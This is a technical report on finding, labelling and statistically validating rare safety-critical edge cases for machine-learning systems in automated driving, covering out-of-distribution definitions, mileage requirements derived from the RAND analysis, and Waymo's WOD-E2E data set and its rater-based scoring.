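# Collecting and labelling safety-critical edge cases for machine-learning validation

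## What counts as an edge case, and what validating a model requires

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that recognises traffic signs, developers collect images, label each with the sign it shows, and use an algorithm to adjust a model until its answers match the labels. Engineers put such models into road vehicles, medical robots and aircraft autopilots, where a wrong answer can injure or kill somebody. Engineers must therefore test the models first, especially in the unusual and dangerous situations where they are most likely to fail. Recorded data contain few of these situations, producing more can be expensive or hazardous, and the correct answer is often hard to establish.

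*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector for a car on the European market to explain where models go wrong. One sign is so rare that only a few training images show it, and the model may never learn it. The paper's diagram locates this failure among nested regions. The outermost region, W, contains everything the car could encounter. Inside W is C, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of stated conditions, such as places, weather, speeds and road types, in which the makers intend the system to work. Inside C is M, the part of the domain that the trained model covers. M never quite fills C, and it also has holes, which the diagram marks B.

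A Chinese sign lies outside C, so no safety claim covers it, and the system only needs to detect that it has left its domain. The rare European sign lies inside C but outside M, so the safety claim covers it but the makers' data do not support that claim. A sign can also land in B: the training images included it, but the developers picked the training settings with the highest overall score, and the resulting model had not learned that particular sign. More images may not fix this, and the overall score will not reveal it, because the model that failed to learn the sign was the one that scored highest. The last two failures are not sharply separate, since Hodge and colleagues elsewhere in the review blame the holes in B partly on insufficient data as well. If the makers intend a car to drive anywhere at all, C is as large as W, and their safety claim must cover even the Chinese sign.

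An edge case is a situation at or near the limits of a system's design that rarely occurs in normal operation. A situation is safety-critical if a wrong response to it can lead to injury, death or serious damage. A label is the recorded correct answer for an example, such as "pedestrian" or "stop here". Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from a model's training data in content or statistical properties.

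Whether an input is OOD depends on the reference point. The Chinese sign is OOD with respect to the design domain, whereas Hodge and colleagues count the rare sign and the unlearned sign as OOD with respect to the model, although both lie inside the domain. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the right label for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same, as when a model trained on daytime images is used in a car at night. A semantic shift affects the labels themselves, for instance when a new class of object appears. Sampling bias is one cause of both, since some examples are too expensive or too dangerous to collect, or occur too rarely.

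### Three data sets and two meanings of "validation"

Developers usually split their labelled examples into three sets. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions of the model and tune the settings that training does not adjust, and hold back the test set for the final measurement. The EU's AI Act makes much the same division. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, validation data are used to evaluate a trained system and tune its "non-learnable parameters", and testing data provide "an independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market.

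To keep the test set independent, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) requires that a separate quality or certification team hold it, that developers never see it, and that the applicant check that no example from it entered development. By contrast, Hodge and colleagues describe a single "verification set" in their account of supervised detectors, used both for tuning and as the unseen test.

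The certification paper also says that all three sets should come from the same distribution, and that the test set should span the ranges of conditions the applicant has defined for the domain. These requirements can conflict, because a random draw from ordinary driving will contain the rare sign only about as often as it appears on the road. Spanning the domain then means deliberately collecting examples of the sign, and how many are enough is a separate statistical question.

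"Validation" means different things in machine learning and safety engineering. In machine learning, it usually refers to a simple performance test on a selected data set, according to *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical AI safety methods. The survey takes its own definitions from the functional-safety standard for cars. Under these definitions, verification determines whether a system meets its requirements, while validation assesses whether those requirements are sufficient for safety or whether somebody overlooked a type of failure or interaction. Validation in this sense usually requires extensive testing of the finished product in real operating conditions.

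Engineers often say that verification means checking that they are building the system right, and validation means checking that they are building the right system. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) reports that some authors find this slogan too coarse, because one can verify or validate the requirements as well as the system. Suppose a sign detector is required to read 99% of signs correctly. If it does so on its validation set, it has passed validation in the machine-learning sense. But if nobody wrote a requirement about signs half covered in snow, the score doesn't show a safety engineer whether it is the right system. The 99% would not settle much by itself either, since Hodge and colleagues point out that failing 1% of the time is enough to create serious hazards.

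Safety validation means gathering evidence that a whole system is safe enough for its use. A good set of edge cases provides some of that evidence by measuring the model where it is weak and exposing requirements that nobody wrote down, but it cannot replace the other evidence.

### Rare, unfamiliar and dangerous

Grouping edge cases together as "hard examples" conflates three different properties. The driving scenarios in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) are useful for distinguishing them.

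How dangerous a situation is, how familiar it is to the model, and how rare it is on the road are separate questions. Overtaking a cyclist on a street without a cycle lane is familiar but can be fatal. Joining a freeway can be unfamiliar but harmless, as in one example where the training data contained lane changes and turns but no freeway entrance. An open railway crossing that the model has never seen is also harmless. A person stepping into the road from behind a parked construction trailer is both unfamiliar and very dangerous. An unfamiliar situation may still be common. Drivers join freeways every day, and the entrance is out-of-distribution only because nobody recorded one. Conversely, if a team in a mild climate deliberately collects snow scenes, snow will be rare on its roads but well covered in its data.

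Hodge and colleagues complain that some authors conflate these properties, using "out-of-distribution" (OOD) as a synonym for "unsafe" and treating an OOD detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. Autonomous systems can operate safely in unknown scenarios, and a shift in the data can even be beneficial, as when a medical data set over-represents a minority group. A scene can also be unsafe while lying well inside the design domain, and an edge case may differ from ordinary input by only a small perturbation.

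A test set chosen only for novelty will fill up with freeway entrances and open railway crossings and leave out the cyclists. Some authors therefore define the cases to include by their potential for harm. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a systematic literature review, defines a critical scenario as one that is relevant to design, safety analysis, verification or validation and carries a potential risk of harm. Risk here combines the likelihood of the scenario with the severity of its consequences. By that definition, the cyclist belongs in the set regardless of how many cyclists the model was trained on.

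### Two ways to define an edge case

"Edge case" has no agreed definition, as Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) found in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*. They quote an influential definition from Koopman and colleagues, who describe an edge case as a rare situation that "still needs specific design attention". "Rare" is relative to a full fleet of cars, which will meet the situation often enough for it to be a problem. Koopman and colleagues accept that, under this definition, a case stops being an edge case once engineers have identified it and dealt with it.

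Vater and colleagues, whom the review also quotes, add novelty to the definition, because something new on the road, such as e-scooters when they first appeared, need not be rare. They also separate edge cases from corner cases. An edge case sits at the boundary of one parameter, such as extremely dense fog. In a corner case, each parameter is normal but the combination is unusual. A pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk in drizzle might be one. Other authors draw the distinction differently, and not always consistently. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* reports the view that not all edge cases are corner cases, but in the next sentence reserves "edge case" for a special sort of corner case, which would make every edge case a corner case. Rahmani and colleagues cover both terms together because the literature uses them interchangeably. That seems sensible, so this report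 uses "edge case" for both.

A more consequential disagreement concerns how to decide whether a given scene qualifies. One approach is to write a catalogue. Breitenstein and colleagues arrange theirs in five levels, from the simplest to detect to the hardest:

- At pixel level something disturbs the image itself, such as a leaf on the windscreen or glare at the end of a tunnel.
- At domain level the surroundings change, as when a car from continental Europe arrives in Britain and everyone is driving on the left.
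- At object level something unexpected appears, such as a bear in a residential street.
- At scene level known objects turn up in odd places or odd numbers: a fallen tree on the road, a demonstration in the city centre.
- At scenario level the difficulty emerges only over a sequence of images, as with the person behind the trailer.

A catalogue of edge cases is useful in practice. Breitenstein and colleagues describe the situations in enough detail to serve "almost as stage directions" for a recording crew. A catalogue also helps organise a range of possibilities far too large to cover by driving around. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), this is why the PEGASUS project, an effort to validate highly automated driving, replaced distance-based testing with scenarios. The levels are also still in use in the benchmark *ExceptionDrive* (2026),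 which describes edge cases as ranging from sensor shifts and unusual objects to rare scene configurations and safety-critical interactions.

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object to defining corner cases by listing examples. They argue that such a list reflects what people find difficult, does not scale to an open world, and takes no account of what is in the training data. Their best example is the major traffic jam, which Breitenstein and colleagues list as an anomaly, even though BMW's and Daimler's level 3 systems (the car drives itself under limited conditions) operate only in traffic jams.

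They propose to measure distance from the training data instead. Let x be what the sensor records, y its label, and P the distribution of the examples seen in training. A new example is an edge case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0. The two main types are semantic and co-variate. In a semantic case, the image as a whole looks familiar but part of it shows something the training labels do not cover, so P(y) ≈ 0. In a co-variate case, the labels are familiar, so P(y) > 0, but the whole input looks different, so P(x) ≈ 0. For a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images without bad weather or aeroplanes, an aeroplane on the road would be a semantic case and fog would be a co-variate case. They also built a detector based on this definition to find edge cases automatically.

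Under this definition, nobody has to foresee a case for it to count as an edge case. The definition also makes precise Koopman and colleagues' observation that fog is no longer an edge case once the fog images go into the training set. But P gives no weight to any image outside the training set, so in practice one needs a smoothed estimate of density and a cut-off, and choosing the cut-off again requires human judgement. The set of edge cases also changes with every retraining, which makes it hard to use as a fixed test for comparing this year's model with last year's. The fallen tree may not even qualify, since Schmidt and colleagues concede that a known object in an unusual place is an edge case only for a model that is sensitive to location.

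The definition's largest gap is that it excludes risky scenes that are common in the training data, such as the one with the cyclist, because they have a high P. Schmidt and colleagues accept this too. They think such scenes call for changed behaviour more than better perception ("drive slowly near parked cars, since children can appear"), and they leave sequences of images to future work. That is reasonable for perception research but not for safety validation, where a collision counts whichever component was at fault. A validation team has good reason to use both a catalogue, which can deliberately include the cyclist, and a distance measure, which can find scenes nobody thought to list. Rahmani and colleagues likewise treat expert knowledge and data analysis as complementary ways of finding edge cases.

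### Too few examples, and no trusted way to label them

Whichever definition a team adopts, it still has to obtain and label examples. Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022) state this problem most clearly in *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems*. They gathered 5,090 peer-reviewed references on safety and AI and read in full the 329 that seemed to deal directly with assuring the safety of AI-based systems.

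Silva Neto and colleagues note that data sets that include records of a system's regular operation contain a small proportion of safety-critical scenarios, and that researchers had not extensively explored how to handle such unbalanced data for safety functions. With so few dangerous scenarios, researchers cannot properly study cases in which a small change in input makes a model behave unsafely. Silva Neto and colleagues expected most of the solution to depend on the application, and found detailed work only in computer vision.

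They conclude that the field lacks a cost-effective process that ensures safe labelling. People make mistakes often enough that safety-critical applications might not be able to rely on a single labelling chain (one line of annotators with no independent second line). Labelling can be automated instead, but this typically relies on algorithms that learn from few labels or none, and the methods for assuring the safety of those algorithms are unfinished. A team that distrusts its annotators therefore ends up relying on a model it cannot yet certify to test another that it also cannot yet certify.

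The dilemma is logically sound, but the evidence for its claim about human annotators is thin. Silva Neto and colleagues give no error rate, and the paper they cite for human failure, by Hong and Aparow, is about configuring a driving simulation. How often annotators err, and on which examples, still needs to be measured. The claim about automatic methods has firmer support. Hodge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran 20 OOD detection algorithms with unreliable training labels. Overall detection performance clearly fell, in ways that were hard to predict, and many of the algorithms could not tell ordinary examples that the model had misclassified from truly unfamiliar ones. Labelling errors can therefore also weaken tools that might help to find edge cases.

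Three years after the Brazilian review, Hodge and colleagues still listed the same two open gaps, the scarcity of data on safety-critical edge cases and the need for a cost-effective way to label training, validation and test sets accurately. They cite Silva Neto and colleagues for both, so this is more a restatement than a second finding.

A survey of people who test driving systems provides independent evidence of this scarcity. In the survey, reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 58.9% of responses mentioned a lack of diversity in edge cases, with both industry and research institutes well represented among them. One respondent wanted a scenario with a car at high speed, in heavy fog, at night, with a black animal suddenly crossing the road. None of these conditions is unusual by itself, but each one added leaves fewer recordings that satisfy them all.

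## Statistical theory: how rarity sets the amount of data needed

The rarer an event is, the more data a team must collect to estimate its frequency, train a model on it, or show that it hardly ever happens. The last of these requires the least mathematics.

Suppose a car has a fatal crash with probability r in each mile, independently of every other mile. It completes one mile without a death with probability 1 − r, and n miles with probability (1 − r)^n, which for small r is very nearly exp(−rn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, a team must drive so far that a car with rate r would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting exp(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is about 3. The team therefore needs

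n ≈ 3/r

miles without a single death.

The same rule applies to labelled images. To show that a detector misreads fewer than one in 1,000 signs half covered in snow, a team needs about 3,000 independently chosen pictures of such signs, and the detector must read all of them correctly. If the detector makes no mistakes on a test set of 50, the team can show only that its error rate is below about 6%.

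*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the rule to road deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so the required distance is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

Cars safer than the average human driver can easily fail this test. A car as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a car twice as safe and about 75% for one ten times as safe. If one death occurs, testing can continue, but the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

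### Measuring a rate takes far more

A record with no deaths gives only an upper bound on the fatality rate. To estimate the rate, a team has to observe some deaths, and the precision of the estimate depends on how many. A count of x independent events has a standard error of about √x, or 1/√x as a fraction of the count. For a 95% confidence interval that extends 20% either side of the estimate, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human driving, observing that many takes 8.8 billion miles.

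Showing an improvement is harder still. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, 5 billion miles would give it an even chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence, and 11 billion would give it an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement the figure is 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". Their results for less severe events are much less discouraging:

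| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

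In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the 400 years that RAND's fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because the fleet has only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. He is right about the years, and the mileage of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, supports his point. Waymo lists driverless mileage through June 2026 that adds up to about 271 million miles across five cities. That is close to the distance needed for the zero-death test, but only 3% of the distance needed to measure a death rate to within 20%.

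A large mileage total can also include too few miles in any one city to measure rare crashes. Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by March 2026. According to the company's statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), a typical human driver would have had roughly 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury over that distance. Such a driver would still have a 30% chance of having none, so even a record of zero would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer on this measure. The same miles were enough to show statistically significant reductions in injury crashes and airbag deployments, which happen far more often.

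### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to count and also hard to learn from. In their 2024 commentary *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng explain why by following a single step of training.

A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to improve some objective, averaged over the situations the model will face. At each step it needs the gradient, which is the amount by which that average would change if each parameter changed slightly. The algorithm cannot compute this over every possible situation. It draws n examples, computes the gradient Yᵢ for each, and takes the mean:

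first estimate = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ

This estimate is correct on average, but any particular batch of examples gives a noisy version of it, with variance Var(Y)/n.

Liu and Feng then divide the examples into ordinary events, A, and critical events, B, and assume that the gradients from ordinary events average out to zero. An ordinary event may still push the parameters one way or another, but the pushes cancel. In that case the algorithm can replace every ordinary gradient by zero:

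second estimate = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ · 1_B(Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the example, and 1_B is 1 if the example is critical and 0 otherwise. The second estimate is also correct on average because the discarded part had a mean of zero.

To compare the noise, let ρ be the share of events that are critical and μ the true gradient for one parameter. Liu and Feng add the assumption that the squared size of a gradient is unrelated to whether the event is critical, so that critical events supply a share ρ of the total E[Y²]. Then

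Var(Y · 1_B) = ρE[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρ(E[Y²] − μ²) = ρVar(Y).

Discarding the ordinary events therefore cuts the variance to at most ρ times what it was. In a 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng suggest one in a million as a plausible value for ρ. At that value, keeping the ordinary events makes the variance at least a million times larger and the typical error at least a thousand times larger. Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, on which one in a million has a rarity of 6. In terms of ρ itself, the minimum factor is 1/ρ.

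Suppose a model has one parameter, and every example pushes it up or down by one unit. Ordinary examples push in either direction with equal probability, critical examples always push up, and one example in a million is critical. The true gradient is then a millionth of a unit upward. Reducing the noise in the gradient estimate to a tenth of that size takes 100 trillion examples, or 100 million if the ordinary examples' contributions are set to zero.

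That is a huge reduction, but 100 million examples is still a lot. The sum in the second formula includes only critical events, but the algorithm still divides by n, the total number of draws, all of which have to be collected. The improved estimator lowers the noise but doesn't make critical events more frequent, so 100 million draws contain only about 100 of them. A batch of 1,000 draws will usually contain none, and the second estimate will then be exactly zero.

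The 100 critical events nearly match RAND's 96 deaths because a crash count already gives every uneventful mile a value of zero. A team that measures a crash rate is therefore using the second kind of estimate from the start. It has no ordinary noise left to discard, and it still needs billions of miles.

Somebody must also decide which events are critical, which Liu and Feng concede is difficult and depends on the task. Suppose an automatic filter finds all 100 critical events among the 100 million draws but wrongly flags one ordinary event in 1,000. Annotators then receive about 100,000 ordinary events along with the 100 critical ones.

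The two assumptions are unlikely to hold at once for a model such as a sign detector. Early in training the second is plausible, as Liu and Feng argue, because the parameters start at random values. But an untrained detector still has much to learn from ordinary pictures, so their gradients do not cancel. Late in training they may nearly cancel, but by then the detector handles ordinary signs well, so the gradients are small and add less noise than the second assumption requires. Liu and Feng reply that neither assumption has to hold strictly. The first is a better fit for their example, in which a model learns to steer the surrounding traffic in ways that challenge the car under test, because that model learns almost nothing from uneventful driving. The factor of a million is more convincing for that task than for perception in general.

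According to the preprint, training on crashes alone would not work, though the theorem might seem to support it. If the objective depends on the crash rate, the gradient has to reflect both the penalty for crashing and the reward for avoiding a crash. A model trained only on crashes cannot learn what distinguishes braking in time from braking too late. The critical set must therefore include near misses. It should also leave out the part of a crash recording before the danger began, so annotators have to mark when an event became critical as well as how it ended.

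### Many hazards, each very rare

So far, this section has treated dangerous events as a single category with a single rate. In practice, a team finds a particular failure, fixes it, and continues testing. How much each fix helps depends on how the total risk is divided among hazards. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two hypothetical cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles.

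In the first case there are 100 kinds of surprise, and the car meets each kind once per 100 million miles. During testing it meets each kind about ten times, so the engineers may be able to fix them all.

In the second case there are 100,000 kinds, each of which the car meets once per 100 billion miles. Testing produces about 1,000 surprises, as before, but nearly all are different kinds, and they cover only 1% of the kinds that exist. After the engineers fix every one, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

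To halve the rate in the second case, the team would have to drive about 69 billion miles and fix every hazard it found. It would have only one example of almost every hazard, so if it trained the model on that example, it would have none left to test whether the training had worked.

Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail. Liu and Feng argue that the real difficulty is the rarity of dangerous situations in a complex environment, and that the shape of the distribution is not essential. They are right about measuring the overall rate. Koopman's two cars have the same rate, so measuring it takes the same number of miles for both. But Koopman is right that the shape matters when engineers try to lower the rate by fixing the problems they find.

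The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that each fix removes exactly one hazard. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Pictures of people in yellow raincoats might well have helped it detect people in yellow work vests too. If fixes generalise like this, 100,000 hazards may come from a few hundred underlying problems. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. But fixes can also achieve less than the argument assumes. Koopman cites a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

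He now thinks there are "too many edge cases to catch them all", and that the useful question is whether developers can catch enough to make the remaining risk tolerable. The answer depends on which of the two invented cases is closer to reality, which can't be determined by arithmetic. A team can get a hint by counting how many surprises are repeats. In the first case, nearly every surprise late in testing is one the engineers have seen before. In the second, they would see only about five repeats among 1,000 surprises in a billion miles.

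### When miles are not interchangeable

All of these calculations assume independent events, unchanged software and stable roads. None of the three assumptions is quite true.

Dangerous events tend to cluster. Suppose a car fails only in ice storms, and its region has one each winter. A bigger fleet will record more miles in that storm but still only one storm a winter, and miles driven in dry weather will reveal nothing about the failure. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call some failures "neither random nor independent". Even a single car's successive decisions depend on one another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes independence between a classifier's successive decisions as "only approximate, at best".

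The software also changes, and Koopman (2025) points out in the same mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that each update, which may come weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. Read strictly, this means that each release starts again at zero miles, which is too severe if an update only changes the route display. But carrying the old miles over is too lenient if engineers have replaced the pedestrian detector. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) tried to allow for change by fitting reliability-growth models, which describe how a failure rate moves as developers revise a system, to 51 months of Waymo's test data. They had to study disengagements, in which a human driver takes over, and which are much more common than fatal crashes.

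As for stable roads, Waymo reported in June 2026 that its operating environment had "changed substantially", with new airport service and a larger area around San Francisco. It added that its safety performance had held up, which is encouraging evidence about those particular changes. Its record still covers only urban roads that the company mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark also changes. The American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, but Kalra and Paddock treated it as fixed to keep their mileage estimates as low as possible.

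These problems mostly mean that the 3/r rule underestimates the miles needed. The rule also ignores everything a team knew about the car before it drove, which has the opposite effect. Suppose an assessor thinks that a car is either as dangerous as a human driver or ten times safer. If she starts out 90% confident that it is the safer car, 275 million miles without a death raise her confidence to over 99%, but if she starts at 10%, they raise it to only 62%.

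An optimistic assessor could exploit this. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the few prior beliefs she can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to RAND's problem, combining road miles with evidence from design and verification.

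The method does not solve the problem. Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on it, wrote in a message quoted by Jones that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one can have beforehand. He agrees that the assumptions behind RAND's calculation are normally wrong, but defends it as a best case. If a company's evidence is inadequate even when every mile counts in full, it would also be inadequate under more realistic assumptions. This seems the right way to use the 3/r rule.

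### Needing fewer miles

Two common ways to reduce the mileage needed are to count events more frequent than crashes and to expose the system to dangerous situations more often than they occur naturally.

Near misses are the obvious events to count instead of crashes. Engineers often define them by time-to-collision, the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of two seconds. If near misses are 1,000 times as common as crashes, a team can measure their rate in a thousandth of the distance needed for crashes.

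To estimate a crash rate from near misses, a developer must assume a ratio between the two, which it can check only by observing crashes. The ratio for human drivers may not hold for an automated system. Waymo's figures through June 2026 show 82% fewer airbag crashes than the human benchmark but 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse. The company's counts imply that human drivers would have had roughly one serious crash for every seven or eight airbag crashes, while Waymo's cars had about one for every 26. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's airbag crashes would therefore have predicted more than three times too many serious ones. This comparison rests on only about three serious crashes, and the estimate would have been too high, whereas for another system it might be too low. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian at all makes no late attempt to brake, so it may have few near misses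 before it hits somebody.

Near misses are also hard to label. In the survey *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Song, Hu and colleagues note that measures such as time-to-collision usually rest on simple models of how road users interact, and work poorly in busy city scenes or where something blocks the view. Salako and Muhammad describe a deeper difficulty, that an uneventful outcome after a safety monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the model used. They also show that if the log records only that the monitor was wrong, without distinguishing a false alarm from a missed danger, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic.

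A team can also investigate each near miss before something similar kills somebody, without converting near misses into a crash rate. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, consider this a possible safety argument, provided that it deals with hazards that affect many cars at once. For example, if a power cut disables every traffic light in a city, many cars face the hazard before the team can learn from the first near miss.

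The other reply is accelerated sampling. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* observes that random testing may use almost its whole budget on safe cases that reveal nothing. To avoid this, a team using importance sampling deliberately over-represents dangerous cases and corrects for this afterwards. If fog, darkness and a crossing animal coincide on one drive in a million, the team might simulate that combination on one drive in ten and count each resulting crash as 1/100,000 of a crash. The estimate is still correct on average and needs far fewer drives.

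The saving comes from information the team must already have. Salako and Muhammad say that such methods typically require fully specified prior beliefs, detailed data or a validated simulation. Liu and Feng say that the weighted estimates can become extremely noisy when a scene has many variables, which is why many of these methods handle only short scenes with few road users. The team must also have thought of the animal and must know how often it appears. If its estimate of that frequency is ten times too low, its estimate of the resulting crashes will be too, however many drives it simulates.

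## Driving records: how often rare cases appear and what finding them takes

Companies that test automated cars keep recordings from the cars' sensors, so these are the obvious place to look for edge cases. Nearly all of the recorded driving is uneventful, and the work is in finding the few useful seconds. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, describe such a search in detail in *WOD-E2E*. They built their data set for research on end-to-end driving, in which a single model turns camera images directly into a path for the car.

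### From 6.4 million miles to about 2,000

To check their method, Xu and colleagues ran it on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. They first applied an automatic filter that combined hand-written rules with multimodal language models, which can interpret images as well as text. The rules use auto-labels, which Waymo's own models attach to a recording to mark where each object is, how it moves and where it will probably go next. One rule, for example, detects vehicles that cut aggressively across the car's lane. The filter kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of those.

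The table converts the miles into hours at 25 miles per hour, the speed Kalra and Paddock assumed for their test fleet.

| Stage | Miles | Share of the logs | Hours of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logs | 6,391,012 | 100% | 256,000 |
| Kept by the filter | 6,888 | 0.11% | 276 |
| Accepted by reviewers | about 2,070 | 0.03% | 83 |
| Rejected by reviewers | about 4,820 | 0.08% | 193 |

About 70% of the review effort therefore goes on footage that is rejected, or 2.3 miles for every mile kept. Reviewing the rejected footage would take one person about five working weeks, whereas watching all the logs would take more than 120 years. Waymo could use a much looser filter. Even if it passed ten times as much footage to reviewers, one person could review it all in less than a year and a half.

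Xu and colleagues' figure of 0.03% is the share that passed both filters, though they present it as the frequency of these scenes in daily driving. If the automatic filter missed any, the true frequency is higher.

A rate of 0.03% is not especially rare compared with crashes. If each case lasts 20 seconds at 25 miles per hour, the accepted miles contain about 15,000 cases, or one for every 430 miles of driving. A driver covering 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every two weeks. Reported crashes, at 190 per 100 million miles, are over 1,000 times rarer. The search has found difficult moments that drivers usually survive, and it provides little evidence about hazards that appear once in 100 million miles.

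### What the data set contains

The published data set has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. Xu and colleagues give the total as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of that length would total about 22 hours. Each segment has video from eight cameras covering all directions around the car, a record of the car's motion, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on.

Nine of the 11 categories name a type of situation: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, debris, special vehicles such as ambulances, and manoeuvres on single-lane and multi-lane roads. A tenth, "Spotlight", contains hand-picked scenes that the team found by searching with Google's Gemini model, and "Others" contains the rest. Each category has more specific criteria. Construction includes road closures that change the route and uniformed people directing traffic, while debris includes animals, broken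 glass and flooded roads.

The team put 2,037 segments in the training set, 479 in the validation set and 1,505 in the test set. Some cities appear only in the test set, which makes it a harder test of how well a model works in new places. Including these cities only in the test set also departs from the rule that all three sets should come from the same distribution.

A test set of 1,505 segments is large given how scarce such material is, but it is too small to support a strong safety claim. If the segments were spread evenly, each category would have about 137. Even if a model handled all 137 correctly, the 3/r rule would only let us conclude that it fails in fewer than about 2% of such scenes.

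### Labelling a decision

A traffic sign has one correct label, but an emergency may have several acceptable responses. Waymo's labellers therefore judge possible paths, in three steps.

Labellers watch the whole segment and then choose the critical moment, which is the earliest frame in which the event is visible. The instructions also ask for a frame in which the car has already started to respond. Xu and colleagues intend this to limit bias from the car's recorded motion, but it could introduce bias because a model under test receives the car's last four seconds of motion. If the car has begun to brake, that motion hints at the answer.

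Next, a prediction model generates up to 64 paths covering the following five seconds. Software groups them by the kind of decision they represent and usually sends fewer than 12 to the labeller. The labeller picks three of these, at least one of which must be a good response.

Finally, trained raters score the three paths from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. If the rules are read literally, a path that hits something loses 2 points and scores 8, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults, as one that ends in a collision usually would, so the penalty for the worst outcomes depends largely on their discretion.

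Waymo released these ratings for the validation set but withheld them for the test set, which it used in a public competition. The training segments have no ratings, only the path the car took.

### Scoring a model against the ratings

The usual measure for end-to-end driving is average distance error, the mean distance between the path a model proposes and the path in the recording. It works fairly well when there is only one sensible thing to do. In an emergency, it can score a dangerous path above a safe one. For example, a scooter falls over in front of the recorded car, which passes two metres to its left. Passing two metres to the right would have been just as safe, but that path is four metres from the recorded one. A path straight into the scooter is only two metres off, so it scores better.

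The Rater Feedback Score compares the model's path with all three rated paths. It draws a box around each rated path at three seconds and again at five. At normal speeds the first box extends 1 metre to either side and 4 metres ahead and behind, and the second extends 1.8 and 7.2 metres. Both shrink, by up to half, when the car is moving slowly. Let s be the raters' score for a path, and let r be the model's distance from that path divided by the size of the box, taking whichever direction gives the larger ratio. The model then earns

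s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

A model gets the full s inside the box, and its score falls quickly outside it. If, at three seconds, a model is 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10, r is 1.5 and the model scores 3.2. If it is back inside the box at five seconds, it scores 10 there. The calculation takes the best score from the three paths at each time and averages the two, which gives this model 6.6. It then raises any result below 4 to 4.

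In the fallen scooter case, passing on the right now earns full marks if the raters had such a path to score. But because scores can't fall below 4 and are averaged over segments, the result doesn't show how bad the worst failures are or how many there are. A model that scores 10 on 70% of segments and 4 on the other 30% averages 8.2. It would rank above a model that scores 8 on every segment, even though the first model strays far from every good path in 30% of them.

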